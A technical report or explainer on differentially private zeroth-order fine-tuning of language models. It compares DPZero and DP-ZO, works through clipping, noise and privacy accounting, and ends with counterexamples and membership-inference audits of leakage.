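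The constants in the main theorem are large. For RoBERTa-large (355 million weights) with n = 1,000 examples, ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a favourable effective rank of r = 20, the theorem's step count is about 700 and its bound on the squared gradient norm is about 20L² at best. This bound is uninformative because gradient norms never exceed L. With the other values fixed, the bound falls below L² only above about 25,000 examples, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 per class. The rates are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they cannot predict the result of a small fine-tuning run.

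The theorem also requires λ to shrink in proportion to d^(−3/2) as d grows. For the RoBERTa-large example above, λ must be below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ times L/ℓ, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻³ in their experiments. The requirement is probably much stricter than necessary, because it assumes that the curvature terms add up in the worst possible way. For a quadratic loss they cancel exactly, and the fraction equals u·g for any λ.

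The theorem also covers only steps that use all n examples, but the language-model experiments used small random batches. A later paper, *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (2025), analyses batches of b examples for methods that also use some public data. It sets σ in proportion to b√(T log(1/δ))/(nε), provided that ε is below a constant times b²T/n². Dividing the noisy sum by b cancels the b in σ, so the noise in the average is of the same order as with full batches, but random batches add sampling error.

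Zhang and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on the number of weights, d, using quadratic losses with d from 20 to 2,000, 10,000 examples and ε = 2. When every direction had the same curvature, all the methods performed worse as d grew, and DPGD-0th performed worst. When the curvatures were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the performance of DPZero and DP-GD was almost independent of d, while that of DPGD-0th still depended on it strongly.

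They also compared the two zeroth-order methods on a real model, RoBERTa-large, at ε = 2. On the question-classification task TREC, DPGD-0th reached 67.0% accuracy and DPZero 82.0%, compared with 32.0% without fine-tuning. DPGD-0th did worse than DPZero, but much better than a penalty growing with d would suggest.

### One step of DP-ZO

DP-ZO, the version by Tang and colleagues, uses random batches from the start. The threshold C now limits the raw loss difference, before any division by 2λ. In the version that regenerates u from a seed as MeZO does, one step goes like this:

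1. Draw a batch in which each of the n examples appears with probability p = B/n.
2. Choose a random seed for u and move the weights to θ + λu.
3. Run a forward pass and record the loss of each example separately.
4. Move the weights to θ − λu.
5. Run a second forward pass and again record the loss of each example.
6. Restore the original weights.
7. For each example, subtract the second loss from the first. Replace any result above C with C, and any result below −C with −C.
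8. Add up the clipped differences, and add one random number with standard deviation σC.
9. Divide by 2λB. Call the result s.
10. Generate u once more and subtract ηsu from the weights.

The private procedure differs from MeZO only in using random batch membership, a separate loss for each example, clipping and noise. Deep-learning software can already return each example's loss instead of the average, so these additions take only a few lines of code.

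Suppose B = 4, λ = 0.01, C = 0.05, σ = 1 and η = 0.001, and the batch happens to contain four examples.

| Example | Loss at θ + λu | Loss at θ − λu | Difference | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.712 | 0.692 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.305 | 1.335 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| 3 | 0.458 | 0.448 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 2.940 | 2.820 | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| Sum | | | 0.120 | 0.050 |

The noise has standard deviation σC = 0.05. If the random draw is −0.020, the noisy sum is 0.030. Dividing by 2λB = 0.08 gives s = 0.375. A weight whose entry in u is 0.8 therefore decreases by 0.001 × 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.0003. Without clipping or noise, s would be 1.5 and the same weight would decrease by 0.0012.

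Removing example 4 would change the clipped sum from 0.050 to 0. That is a change of exactly C, the most that any one record can cause, however unusual its text. Without clipping, example 4 would have accounted for the whole sum.

The noise can also reverse a step. About 16% of the time, the draw is below −0.05, which makes the noisy sum negative and moves the weights the wrong way along u. Real runs are noisier. In the main experiments of Tang and colleagues at ε = 1, σ is 16.4 and the expected batch size is 16, so the standard deviation of the noise is slightly larger than the largest sum that 16 clipped differences can produce. Individual steps are then only a little better than random, and training relies on the average effect of tens of thousands of them.

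The division uses the expected batch size B even when a random batch contains more or fewer examples. The actual size depends on which records are in the dataset, so dividing by it would use private information that the noise does not protect.

The program also has to draw the privacy noise from a separate random number generator with a secret seed. Tang and colleagues treat the directions as public, so an attacker may know the seeds that produce them. If the program regenerated u from such a seed and then drew the noise from the same generator, the attacker could calculate the noise and subtract it.

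Every value of s is a private output, and so are all the weights computed from it. Publishing the list of seeds and values of s reveals no more than the guarantee allows, even though anyone with the original model can use the list to rebuild the fine-tuned one.

A DP-ZO run and a DP-SGD run with the same p, σ and T have the same ε and δ, because the privacy that Gaussian noise provides does not depend on the number of coordinates. Tang and colleagues calculate σ with the numerical software used for DP-SGD. Zhang and colleagues use a closed formula in their theorem, which is convenient for a proof but adds more noise than necessary. For 10,000 full-batch steps at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ ≈ 990, whereas the exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives about 400.

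With random batches, adding a record and removing one can give slightly different values of ε, and neither is always the larger. Tang and colleagues found that the Microsoft library they used calculates ε for only one of the two cases. They rechecked their settings with a Google library that takes the worse case, and the guarantees held.

### More than one direction per step

An optimiser can measure the loss along K directions per step and average the results, but each example then affects K private numbers instead of one. To keep the same privacy guarantee, Tang and colleagues multiply the standard deviation of the noise in each number by √K. Averaging the K independent noise vectors divides their length by √K, so the update has as much noise as with one direction. The underlying gradient estimate becomes more precise, but each step takes K times as many forward passes. In initial experiments,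 Tang and colleagues found no improvement from using more directions and kept K = 1.

The privacy guarantee from that calculation covers every intermediate version of the model. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) analyses the case where an attacker cannot see the intermediate versions. Its bound on the privacy loss stops growing after a certain number of steps. For a fixed level of usefulness, the bound also improves as K increases, and directions at right angles to each other give a significantly better bound than independent random ones. These advantages apply only if the trainer keeps the intermediate weights secret.

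### How DPZero and DP-ZO differ

DP-ZO and DPZero are almost identical, but their clipping thresholds are not interchangeable. DPZero clips the loss difference after dividing it by 2λ, so the threshold of 0.05 in the example corresponds to 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 in DPZero. Reducing λ in DP-ZO without reducing C in proportion leaves steeper slopes unclipped and adds more noise to the update.

The two papers also define neighbouring datasets differently. Tang and colleagues define them as differing by the addition or removal of one record, which changes the sum by at most C, while Zhang and colleagues allow one record to be replaced with another, which can change the sum by 2C. For example, replacing example 4 with a record whose clipped difference is −0.05 would change the sum from 0.05 to −0.05. With full batches and the same stated ε and δ, Zhang and colleagues' DPZero therefore needs twice the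 noise, but its guarantee is stronger.

The theory for DPZero draws u from a sphere, whereas DP-ZO draws the entries of u from a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues chose the sphere because a fixed length makes it easier to limit the effect of the rare cases where clipping happens. The two distributions are nearly the same in high dimensions. With 355 million weights, the length of a normal vector typically differs from √d by about 0.004%.

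Both groups found in experiments that the choice between spherical and normal directions hardly matters. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B on the question-answering task SQuAD and got F1 scores of 82.32 with spherical directions and 82.28 with normal ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on sentiment classification with RoBERTa-large. At ε = 2, normal directions gave 91.8% on SST-2 and 47.1% on its five-class version SST-5, and spherical directions gave 91.5% and 47.4%. Zhang and colleagues used normal directions in the rest of their language-model experiments because these are simpler to generate.

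Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the convergence theory. Tang and colleagues test the method on larger models, measure privacy leakage, and show that Laplace noise can replace Gaussian noise when a user wants pure ε-DP, but they offer no convergence theorem.

Zhang and colleagues presented DPZero at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and the full paper at ICML in 2024. In the full paper, they write that Tang and colleagues concurrently discovered the same algorithm, apart from a minor difference in how they draw u, after the workshop version was released. Tang and colleagues describe the two works as independent and concurrent, and credit Zhang and colleagues with the convergence guarantee.

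Zhang and colleagues also mention DP-ZOSO, a successor to their workshop paper. It trains in stages and adds a quadratic penalty to the loss. DP-ZOSO scored higher than DPZero in experiments, but it has more settings to tune and its guarantees again depend on d.

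## Choosing the clipping threshold, batch size, steps and noise

Setting up a private zeroth-order run requires choosing a clipping threshold C, a batch size B, a number of steps T and a number of directions per step K. Accounting software can then find the smallest noise multiplier σ that achieves a given privacy guarantee (ε, δ).

For example, in their main experiment, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-13B with LoRA on n = 1,000 examples per task, using B = 16, T = 75,000, K = 1 and a perturbation scale of λ = 0.01. They clipped each raw loss difference to C = 0.05. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, these choices require σ = 16.4.

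### Weak steps and long runs

The noise on the batch average has standard deviation σC/B ≈ 0.051, slightly more than the largest possible average of the clipped differences, 0.05. The actual average is usually much smaller because positive and negative differences partly cancel. If its typical size is 0.01, the noise flips its sign in about 44% of steps, and those steps move the weights the wrong way along u.

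Training still works because the errors partly cancel. If the gradient stayed constant, progress in its direction would grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, while the error from the noise would grow only as √T. After 75,000 steps, progress would be about √75,000 × 0.01/0.051 ≈ 53 times the typical error.

However, a longer run needs more noise at each step. The table gives the noise multipliers that Tang and colleagues used with 1,000 examples and δ = 10⁻⁵.

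| Run | B | T | σ for ε = 0.5 | σ for ε = 1 | σ for ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-ZO with LoRA | 16 | 75,000 | 30.9 | 16.4 | 4.8 |
| DP-ZO, all weights | 16 | 10,000 | 11.47 | 6.08 | 1.88 |
| DP-SGD | 64 | 200 | 6.60 | 3.59 | 1.28 |

One DP-ZO run is 7.5 times as long as the other, and at ε = 1 its noise multiplier is larger by a factor of √7.5 ≈ 2.7. In the shorter run, σ = 6.08 and the noise on the batch average is only 0.019. After 10,000 steps, the total progress in the example would be √10,000 × 0.01/0.019 ≈ 53 times the error, the same ratio as in the longer run.

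A longer run does not average away more of the privacy noise, but it allows smaller steps. The two-point estimate is so imprecise that the learning rate has to be low, and the weights then need many steps to move far enough.

### How the accounting works

Poisson sampling includes each example in each batch independently with probability p = 16/1,000 = 0.016. The batch size varies from step to step, mostly between 8 and 24 and occasionally above 30, so the processor needs some spare memory. Over the whole run, each example takes part in about 1,200 steps.

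To calculate ε, the software compares two datasets that differ by one record. In the worst case, the noisy sum divided by C has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ when the record is missing. When the record is in the data, the mean is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of how many times more likely that outcome is under one dataset than under the other. Losses from successive steps add up, and the total loss Y determines the guarantee:

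δ = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Y))],

where the expectation is over outcomes from the dataset in the numerator of that ratio.

No simple formula gives the distribution of Y, so the software divides the range of one step's privacy loss into small intervals and numerically combines 75,000 copies of the resulting distribution. It also bounds the rounding error and returns a lower and an upper value for ε. Tang and colleagues chose σ so that the upper value stayed within the target.

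A reader can roughly check a published ε by hand. A record is in the batch with probability p, so on average it shifts the noisy sum by pC instead of C. When σ is well above 1 and the run is long, the whole run is about as private as a single Gaussian release with

μ ≈ p√T/σ.

For the worked example, μ ≈ 0.016 × 274/16.4 ≈ 0.267. The exact formula for Gaussian noise then gives ε ≈ 1.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which agrees with the software. Without random sampling, μ would be 16.7 and the guarantee would be meaningless. The approximation underestimates the privacy loss when σ is close to 1, so it is useful for checking a paper for mistakes, but a real run still needs the software.

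### Batch size and number of steps

The batch size B has little effect on the privacy noise in the batch average, because σ grows in proportion to B and averaging divides the noise by B. For example, increasing B from 16 to 128 in a run of 10,000 steps raises σ from about 6 to about 48, but the noise in the average stays at 0.019. This no longer holds when σ is near 1 or lower, because reducing B then doesn't reduce the required σ in proportion. A larger batch reduces the sampling error but takes proportionally more computation.

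Tang and colleagues tested both settings on SQuAD with OPT-13B and LoRA, starting from B = 16 and T = 10,000. Each F1 score in the table is an average over five runs.

| Change | Start | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch, T = 10,000 | 81.35 | 81.63 | 81.47 | 81.72 |
| More steps, B = 16 | 81.35 | 81.65 | 81.42 | 82.52 |

They conclude that extra steps help more than larger batches, so they chose 75,000 steps. The evidence for this is weak, because only the last score in the second row stands out, and 40,000 steps did slightly worse than 20,000. In their main run at ε = 1, individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, so the average of five runs is uncertain by about 0.4. The gain of 1.2 points from eight times as many steps is probably real, but it is small for eight times the computation, so a trainer with limited computing resources loses little by stopping at 10,000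 steps.

More steps can also make the result worse. In *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, Gong and Li trained DPZero for 100, 200 and 300 epochs (passes through the data), adjusting σ each time. Across their image and text tasks, 200 epochs gave the best results, and they attribute the decline after that to the extra noise. In theory, a lower learning rate can offset this noise in a longer run, but only if the trainer searches for a suitable rate.

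Epochs are a poor unit for comparing runs on datasets of different sizes. With a batch size of 64, 200 epochs take about 4,800 steps on a fine-tuning task with 1,536 examples, but about 150,000 steps on the image dataset CIFAR-10. Tang and colleagues' main run lasts 1,200 epochs.

DP-SGD benefits much less from a longer run. Tang and colleagues ran it for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps and saw no significant improvement beyond 200.

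### The clipping threshold

Changing the clipping threshold C does not change ε, because the standard deviation of the noise, σC, changes in proportion. C affects only how well the model trains. A high threshold adds more noise even though few examples have loss differences large enough to need it, and a low one removes most of the information about how much each example's loss differs between perturbations along u and −u.

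Tang and colleagues compared four thresholds on SQuAD with σ = 15.9, B = 16 and T = 10,000, which gives ε = 0.35.

| C (on the raw loss difference) | Noise on the batch average | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 66.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 74.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 76.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 75.39 |

Setting the threshold too high hurts performance much more than setting it too low. Raising it from 0.05 to 1 lowers the score by almost 11 points, while reducing it to 0.01 lowers the score by 1.4. The model still learns almost as well at C = 0.01, even though many examples probably contribute little more than the sign of their loss difference.

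A good threshold for one model can be much too high or too low for another. Zhang and colleagues clip the loss difference after dividing it by 2λ, and searched thresholds from 50 to 400 for RoBERTa-large and from 10 to 200 for OPT models. They note that these have the same order of magnitude as the 0.05 used by Tang and colleagues. This holds for the runs that train all the weights, where λ = 0.001 and the equivalent threshold is 0.05/0.002 = 25. In the LoRA runs, λ = 0.01 and the equivalent is 2.5. A lower threshold is plausible for LoRA because a typical slope along u is about as large as the gradient of the trained weights, and LoRA trains far fewer weights. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, Gong and Li used a threshold of 1.

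The clipping threshold and the learning rate have to be chosen together. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SNLI with different combinations of the two and found that higher thresholds work best with lower learning rates. Clipping also seemed to help MeZO, which has no privacy noise. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, MeZO failed to converge without clipping but converged with it and gave better results.

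### Why clipping can raise accuracy

Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, investigated this effect on RoBERTa and OPT models without privacy noise. Their thresholds, like those of DPZero, apply to the loss difference divided by 2λ. They prove that for very small λ, the clipped estimate averages to

(1/B) Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ, with wᵢ = 2Φ(C/‖gᵢ‖) − 1,

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The slope u·gᵢ is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖gᵢ‖, so the weight wᵢ is exactly the probability that the example escapes clipping. Examples with long gradients, which the model usually finds hard, get less weight.

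When C is far below all the gradient lengths, wᵢ is approximately 0.8C/‖gᵢ‖. Each example's contribution along its own gradient then has the same size, about 0.8C, and the size of an average step depends only on the product of C and the learning rate η. Gollapudi and colleagues observed this in a grid search on RoBERTa over four tasks, where the best learning rate for each finite threshold satisfied ηC = 5 × 10⁻⁴. Clipping dominated training for thresholds up to 100, while runs with thresholds of 500 or more behaved like unclipped ones.

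In private runs, the privacy noise in an update is also proportional to ηC, so when clipping dominates, lowering C and raising η by the same factor changes neither the average step nor the noise. This suggests that a trainer can fix a low threshold and tune only the learning rate, instead of searching a grid over both. The best ηC may be lower with privacy noise than the value Gollapudi and colleagues found without it.

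For RoBERTa-large, Zhang and colleagues instead fixed η at 10⁻⁶ and varied C from 50 to 400, so they never tried a threshold such as 5 with a learning rate high enough to compensate. They acknowledge that tuning the learning rate better could improve their results.

Gollapudi and colleagues found that clipping each example in zeroth-order training gave a modest but consistent gain in accuracy. On SNLI, thresholds from 5 to 100 reached 82.6% to 83.0%, compared with 80.9% without clipping. Clipping the batch average instead reached only 81.1%, so the gain does not come only from preventing very large steps. Ordinary gradient-based SGD gained much less from clipping each example (88.2%, compared with 87.8%) and worked well over a wide range of learning rates. In zeroth-order training, a learning rate above the best one could reduce accuracy to chance.

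Clipping appears to raise accuracy mainly because some training labels are wrong or debatable. When Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the SNLI examples, the model trained with clipping reached 73.7% accuracy and the one trained without it reached 68.1%. The program clipped the mislabelled examples much more often than the rest. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss and training without clipping also raised accuracy, but slightly less than clipping did.

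The clipped models were also overconfident. On SNLI, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 2 percentage points without clipping and 11 to 14 with it. Clipping also raised the loss, from 0.45 to 0.70 at C = 10. Normally a confident wrong answer produces a large gradient, which quickly lowers the model's confidence, but clipping limits this correction. Private zeroth-order training always clips each example, so it is likely to have the same problem. Anyone who uses the model's probabilities, and not just its top answer, should check their calibration after training.

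The gain from clipping also complicates comparisons between private and non-private results. A private run has both the benefit of clipping and the harm from noise, while the usual non-private baseline has neither. The difference between them can therefore understate how much the noise reduces accuracy. Clipping the baseline as well would separate the two effects.

### Several directions per step

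With K directions, each released number needs noise with K times the variance, but averaging over the directions leaves the update with the same privacy noise as one direction would. Using more directions therefore only makes the gradient estimate more precise. If the loss has effective rank r, the factor by which imprecision slows training falls from r + 2 to (r + K + 1)/K, so the optimiser can use a learning rate almost K times higher as long as K is much smaller than r.

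A fair comparison has to hold the number of forward passes constant, so a run with K directions has only T/K steps. The shorter run allows σ to fall by a factor of √K, while the learning rate rises by a factor of K. Each step therefore adds √K times as much noise to the weights, but there are only 1/K as many steps, so the accumulated noise is the same. In theory, then, using K directions has about the same benefit as taking K times as many steps, so it helps when the number of steps is fixed but makes little difference when the amount of computation is fixed.

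This may explain why the published results disagree. Tang and colleagues found no improvement from extra directions in initial experiments and used one. Gong and Li found that DPZero did better with five directions than with one on all four of their tasks.

| Task | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, from scratch) | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (images, fine-tuning) | 25.5 | 27.9 |
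| IMDB (film reviews, from scratch) | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| MNLI (does one text imply another?, fine-tuning) | 55.4 | 62.6 |

Training lasted 200 epochs in both cases, so the runs with five directions used five times as many forward passes. The comparison also used only one random seed. It shows that extra directions can be worth the extra computation, but not that they are better than extra steps. Extra directions may be preferable in practice because a computer can evaluate them in parallel, whereas steps must run in sequence.

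Using more directions improves accuracy less when public data helps to choose them. In two methods that Gong and Li built on public gradients, increasing the number of directions from one to five changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +2.3 points.

According to Tang and colleagues, an algorithm in *Private Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) draws d directions for every data point and achieves the best possible dependence on d. This result is theoretical, since a model with a billion parameters would need a billion directions per example, which is infeasible.

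In recent work on non-private training, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré got better results than MeZO by using many directions, large batches and few steps. The calculations for B and K suggest that privacy noise alone would not rule out this combination, because neither B nor K changes the total noise for a given amount of progress.

*PACZero* (2026) states that existing differentially private zeroth-order methods all clip and add noise to one number per direction, and attributes their loss of accuracy to this mechanism. PACZero instead reduces the information to signs before each release. It uses PAC privacy, a different definition of privacy, so its privacy levels are not interchangeable with values of ε.

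### Laplace noise and pure ε-DP

Gaussian noise always leaves a small δ. A trainer who needs δ = 0 can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution instead. The Laplace density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale, so shifting the distribution by C changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(C/b). Tang and colleagues set b = σC, which makes the standard deviation of the noise √2 times σC.

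If a record is certain to be in the batch, one step has ε = 1/σ. With random sampling, the record is in the batch with probability p, and the factor e^(1/σ) falls to 1 − p + pe^(1/σ). Adding up the ε's of T steps gives

ε = T · log(1 + p(e^(1/σ) − 1)).

For pure ε-DP, Tang and colleagues used T = 2,000 steps, a batch size of B = 20 and n = 1,000 training examples, so the sampling rate is p = B/n = 0.02. With a noise scale of σ = 10.5, each step adds ln(1 + p(e^(1/σ) − 1)) ≈ 0.001996 to ε, and 2,000 steps give ε ≈ 3.99.

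Under pure ε-DP, the run has to be short because each step's ε adds directly to the total, so σ must grow in proportion to T instead of √T. At ε = 4, a run of 75,000 steps with B = 16 would need σ ≈ 300, and the noise would be about 27 times the largest possible sum of 16 clipped differences.

The same noise can also give very different values of ε, depending on δ. Tang and colleagues calculated that 75,000 steps with B = 16 and Laplace noise of σ = 16.3 satisfy ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This is a strong guarantee that allows a one-in-100,000 exception. With δ = 0, the formula gives ε ≈ 76 for the same run, which is almost no guarantee.

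On SQuAD with OPT-13B, DP-ZO reached an F1 score of 73.52 under pure ε-DP at ε = 4, and 78.82 at ε = 15. The model scored 46.23 without fine-tuning and 86.85 after fine-tuning without privacy. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 1,000 raised the score at ε = 4 to 79.89, because the lower sampling rate allows less noise. Tang and colleagues describe this as the first useful result for a large language model under pure ε-DP at a conservative ε.

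DP-SGD with Laplace noise reached only 47.25 for ε from 4 to 15, barely better than no training, and was still behind DP-ZO at ε = 10,450. Laplace noise has to be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, which for a vector of d numbers can be √d times the vector's length. With 6.5 million trained numbers, a plausible size for LoRA, √d is about 2,550. For a single number, the sum and the length are equal, so DP-ZO doesn't need this extra noise. This is the clearest case in which releasing one number instead of a gradient improves accuracy as well as memory use.

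Laplace noise has no such advantage when δ can be positive. The table compares the two kinds of noise for DP-ZO on SQuAD at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 80.10 | 82.28 | 83.87 |
| Laplace | 77.58 | 80.49 | 82.94 |

The two versions use almost the same σ, for example 16.4 and 16.3 at ε = 1. The Laplace noise therefore has a standard deviation about 40% higher, which is consistent with that version's lower scores.

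### Errors that invalidate the stated ε

A mistake in the privacy calculation does not stop training or produce a warning, and often makes the accuracy look better. The following examples start from the run with σ = 16.4, where the correct ε is 1.

It is easy to get the sensitivity wrong because papers define neighbouring datasets differently. Calculating the noise for adding or removing a record, but stating the guarantee for replacing one, gives an actual ε of a little over 2. Omitting the factor √K from the noise is just as serious, and with K = 5 directions it gives an ε of about 2.4.

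Confusing the units of C does far more damage. Suppose λ = 0.01 and a program divides the loss difference by 2λ and clips the result at 2.5, but adds noise calculated for the equivalent threshold on the raw difference, 0.05. The noise is then 50 times too small, and the run has no meaningful privacy protection. Clipping the batch average instead of each example also invalidates the calculation.

Most training software shuffles the data and cuts it into batches by default, but the usual calculation does not cover this method because every example takes part exactly once per epoch. A simple bound that ignores any benefit from random sampling still applies. Each example takes part in 1,200 steps, which gives μ = √1,200/16.4 ≈ 2.1 and ε ≈ 10.7. The actual guarantee may be better, but the ε = 1 reported by the software is not proven. Drawing the batches independently, as Tang and colleagues did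 in their private runs, solves this problem.

Accounting software can underestimate ε if it considers only adding or only removing a record. The correct procedure is to calculate ε for each case over the whole run and take the larger value. Tang and colleagues estimated some of their Laplace guarantees by simulation with ten billion samples, which has a small chance of giving a wrong estimate. Their check with the Google library, which calculates an upper bound, confirmed these results too.

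The privacy loss from tuning is the hardest to notice, because the ε calculated for each run can be correct. Tang and colleagues searched five learning rates for each setting. If a trainer did this on private records at ε = 1 per run, the five models together would have μ = √5 × 0.267 ≈ 0.6 and ε ≈ 2.4. Publishing only the best model does not restore ε = 1, since the choice depends on all five. For MNLI, Gong and Li combined seven thresholds with several learning rates, for dozens of runs. Forty runs at ε = 1 each would have a combined ε of about 8.

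Researchers who test methods on public benchmarks harm nobody by leaving the search for settings out of their privacy accounting, but their reported ε covers only the final run. A hospital or bank that repeats the search on real records has to count every run or choose the settings on similar public data. If the validation data contains private records, picking the model that scores best on it reveals something about them, and the noise added during training does not protect them. Stopping a run early because of its exact training loss, or publishing a log of that loss, also reveals something about the private records, because no noise has been added to the loss.

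## What the trained model can still reveal

The usual privacy calculation treats the random directions as public. Keeping them secret might hide some information about the data, and training might need less noise or none. Tang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both raised this possibility and left it open.

### A record that random directions cannot hide

Gupta and colleagues answered the question with a simple counterexample. Each training record is a vector xᵢ of length at most 1, and the loss at weights θ is

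L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖ · ‖θ‖².

In one dataset, every record is the zero vector, so the loss is zero everywhere. In the neighbouring dataset, one record has length 1, so the loss is ‖θ‖²/n. This function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction at no less than some fixed rate, and its minimum is at θ = 0.

Suppose both runs start from the same known weights θ₀ ≠ 0 and add no noise. On the first dataset, every forward pass gives a loss of 0, so the gradient estimate is zero and the weights never move. On the second dataset, the first gradient estimate is (2/n)(u·θ₀)u, which is zero only if u is exactly perpendicular to θ₀. This has probability zero, as does a later return to exactly θ₀. An attacker who sees only the final weights can compare them with θ₀ and tell the two datasets apart with certainty.

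The output equals θ₀ with probability 1 for one dataset and 0 for the other. The differential privacy inequality then becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which no finite ε can satisfy unless δ = 1. Taking more steps or averaging over several directions does not help. DPZero and DP-ZO avoid the problem because their noise moves the weights even when every loss is zero.

Fine-tuning the whole of a published model starts from known weights, so the relevant case is the fixed starting point. Gupta and colleagues also considered a random starting point, with each weight drawn from a normal distribution. Their example uses the linear loss −(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ·θ. If all the records are zero, the final weights equal the starting weights. If one record has length L and points along the first coordinate, each step adds η(L/n)z² to the first weight, where η is the learning rate and z is the first entry of u. Since z² is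 never negative, every step moves the weight in the same direction, and the average movement after T steps is ηLT/n.

Random starting weights can hide a movement no larger than about their standard deviation. With n = 1,000, L = 100 and η = 0.001, the weight moves by an average of 0.0001 per step, or 1 after 10,000 steps. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.03, that is 33 standard deviations. Gupta and colleagues prove that ε must grow at least as fast as T^(4/3) in this example, for any δ up to about T^(−2/3)/48, until the weights reach the edge of the region that training allows. Privacy loss therefore grows faster than the number of steps, even though the attacker never sees the starting weights or any intermediate ones.

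A differential privacy guarantee has to cover every pair of neighbouring datasets, so one pair that violates it is enough to rule it out, even though nobody trains a model on records that all have zero loss. A guarantee for a restricted set of losses is still possible.

### Directions from a solid ball

*Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators* (Wang and Tang, 2026) proves such a guarantee without any added noise. (Yujie Tang did not work on DP-ZO.) The paper studies a network of computers that each have a private loss function and train together by repeatedly sharing their weights with their neighbours. The attacker sees all the shared weights but not the random directions. The guarantee limits what the attacker can learn if someone replaces one computer's loss function with another.

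Their starting point is the shape of the set of possible estimates. For very small λ, the two-point estimate is proportional to y = (u·g)u, where g is the gradient. If u has length 1, then

‖y‖² = (u·g)² = y·g,

so y always lies on the surface of a sphere that has g as a diameter. A different gradient gives a different sphere, and the two surfaces meet only in a set of probability zero. An attacker who sees one exact estimate can therefore tell which of two gradients produced it, however similar they are. Directions of fixed length, such as those in the theory for DPZero, offer no protection of their own even when neither gradient is zero.

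Wang and Tang instead draw u uniformly from the solid unit ball, so its length is random too. The possible estimates then fill the inside of the sphere. The balls for two similar gradients largely overlap, so most estimates could have come from either gradient. Usually each ball also has a thin crescent outside the other, so pure ε-DP, which requires δ = 0, is still impossible.

The guarantee depends on the relative difference between the two gradients,

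D = 2‖g − g′‖ / ‖g + g′‖.

If D is less than 2 tanh(ε/d), where d is the number of weights, one step satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

δ = (1/π) arcsin(D / (2 tanh(ε/d))) + 4D/(π(4 − D²)) + (dD/2) · (1 + (1/π) ln((2 + D)/D)).

Wang and Tang assume that D stays below a fixed limit, less than 2, at every value of the weights, which is why their conclusion differs from that of Gupta and colleagues. The counterexample violates this assumption because one gradient is zero and the other is not, which gives D = 2. Drawing u from the ball would not have helped, because the estimate is still zero whenever the gradient is zero.

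The assumption is very strict. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula requires D to be below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ with 64 weights, and below about 3 × 10⁻¹³ with 6.5 million, a plausible number for LoRA. If all examples have gradients of similar size, replacing one of 1,000 typically changes the average gradient by around one part in a thousand. The guarantee is therefore not useful for fine-tuning a language model.

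The guarantee also requires the two losses to have exactly the same stationary points (places where the gradient is zero), which Wang and Tang acknowledge may be restrictive. The proof covers the exact slope u·g, the limit as λ goes to zero, and not the difference between two forward passes that a program computes. The guarantee does not get worse as training continues if the replaced loss function affects only one round, but the privacy losses add up if it affects every round, as a record in an ordinary training set can.

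An earlier argument by Gratton and colleagues relied on averaging over many directions, which makes the estimate approximately Gaussian, like added noise. Wang and Tang point out that averaging also reduces the randomness meant to protect the data, and that the earlier guarantee leaves out the approximation error.

Another experiment tested how well an attacker could reconstruct private data. Ten computers each held one 8-by-8 image of a handwritten digit, and each computer's loss was half the squared distance between the weights and its image. With ordinary gradients, the attacker recovered every image after one round. With directions of fixed length, each round gave one exact linear equation for the 64 pixels, so 64 rounds were enough to recover the image almost perfectly. With directions drawn from the ball, the relative error was still 2.4% after 128 rounds and 0.6% after 1,024.

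Random lengths slowed the attack but did not stop it. This does not contradict the theorem, because two different images give losses with different minima, which violates the assumption about D.

### Membership inference tests

Tang and colleagues measured leakage with a membership inference attack, an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. They used artificial records called canaries, following an auditing method that several of them had helped develop. For each canary, they added a new token to the model's vocabulary, which makes the canaries easier to detect than ordinary text.

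They report the attack's AUC, the area under the curve of true detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the attack scores a random canary from the training data higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect attack gives 100%.

| Privacy level | DP-ZO | DP-SGD | Approximate maximum for any attack on one record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 54 |
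| ε = 1 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 58 |
| ε = 4 | 55.6 | 61.5 | 74 |
| ε = 10 | 58.8 | 71.9 | 92 |
| No noise | 71.4 | 100.0 | 100 |

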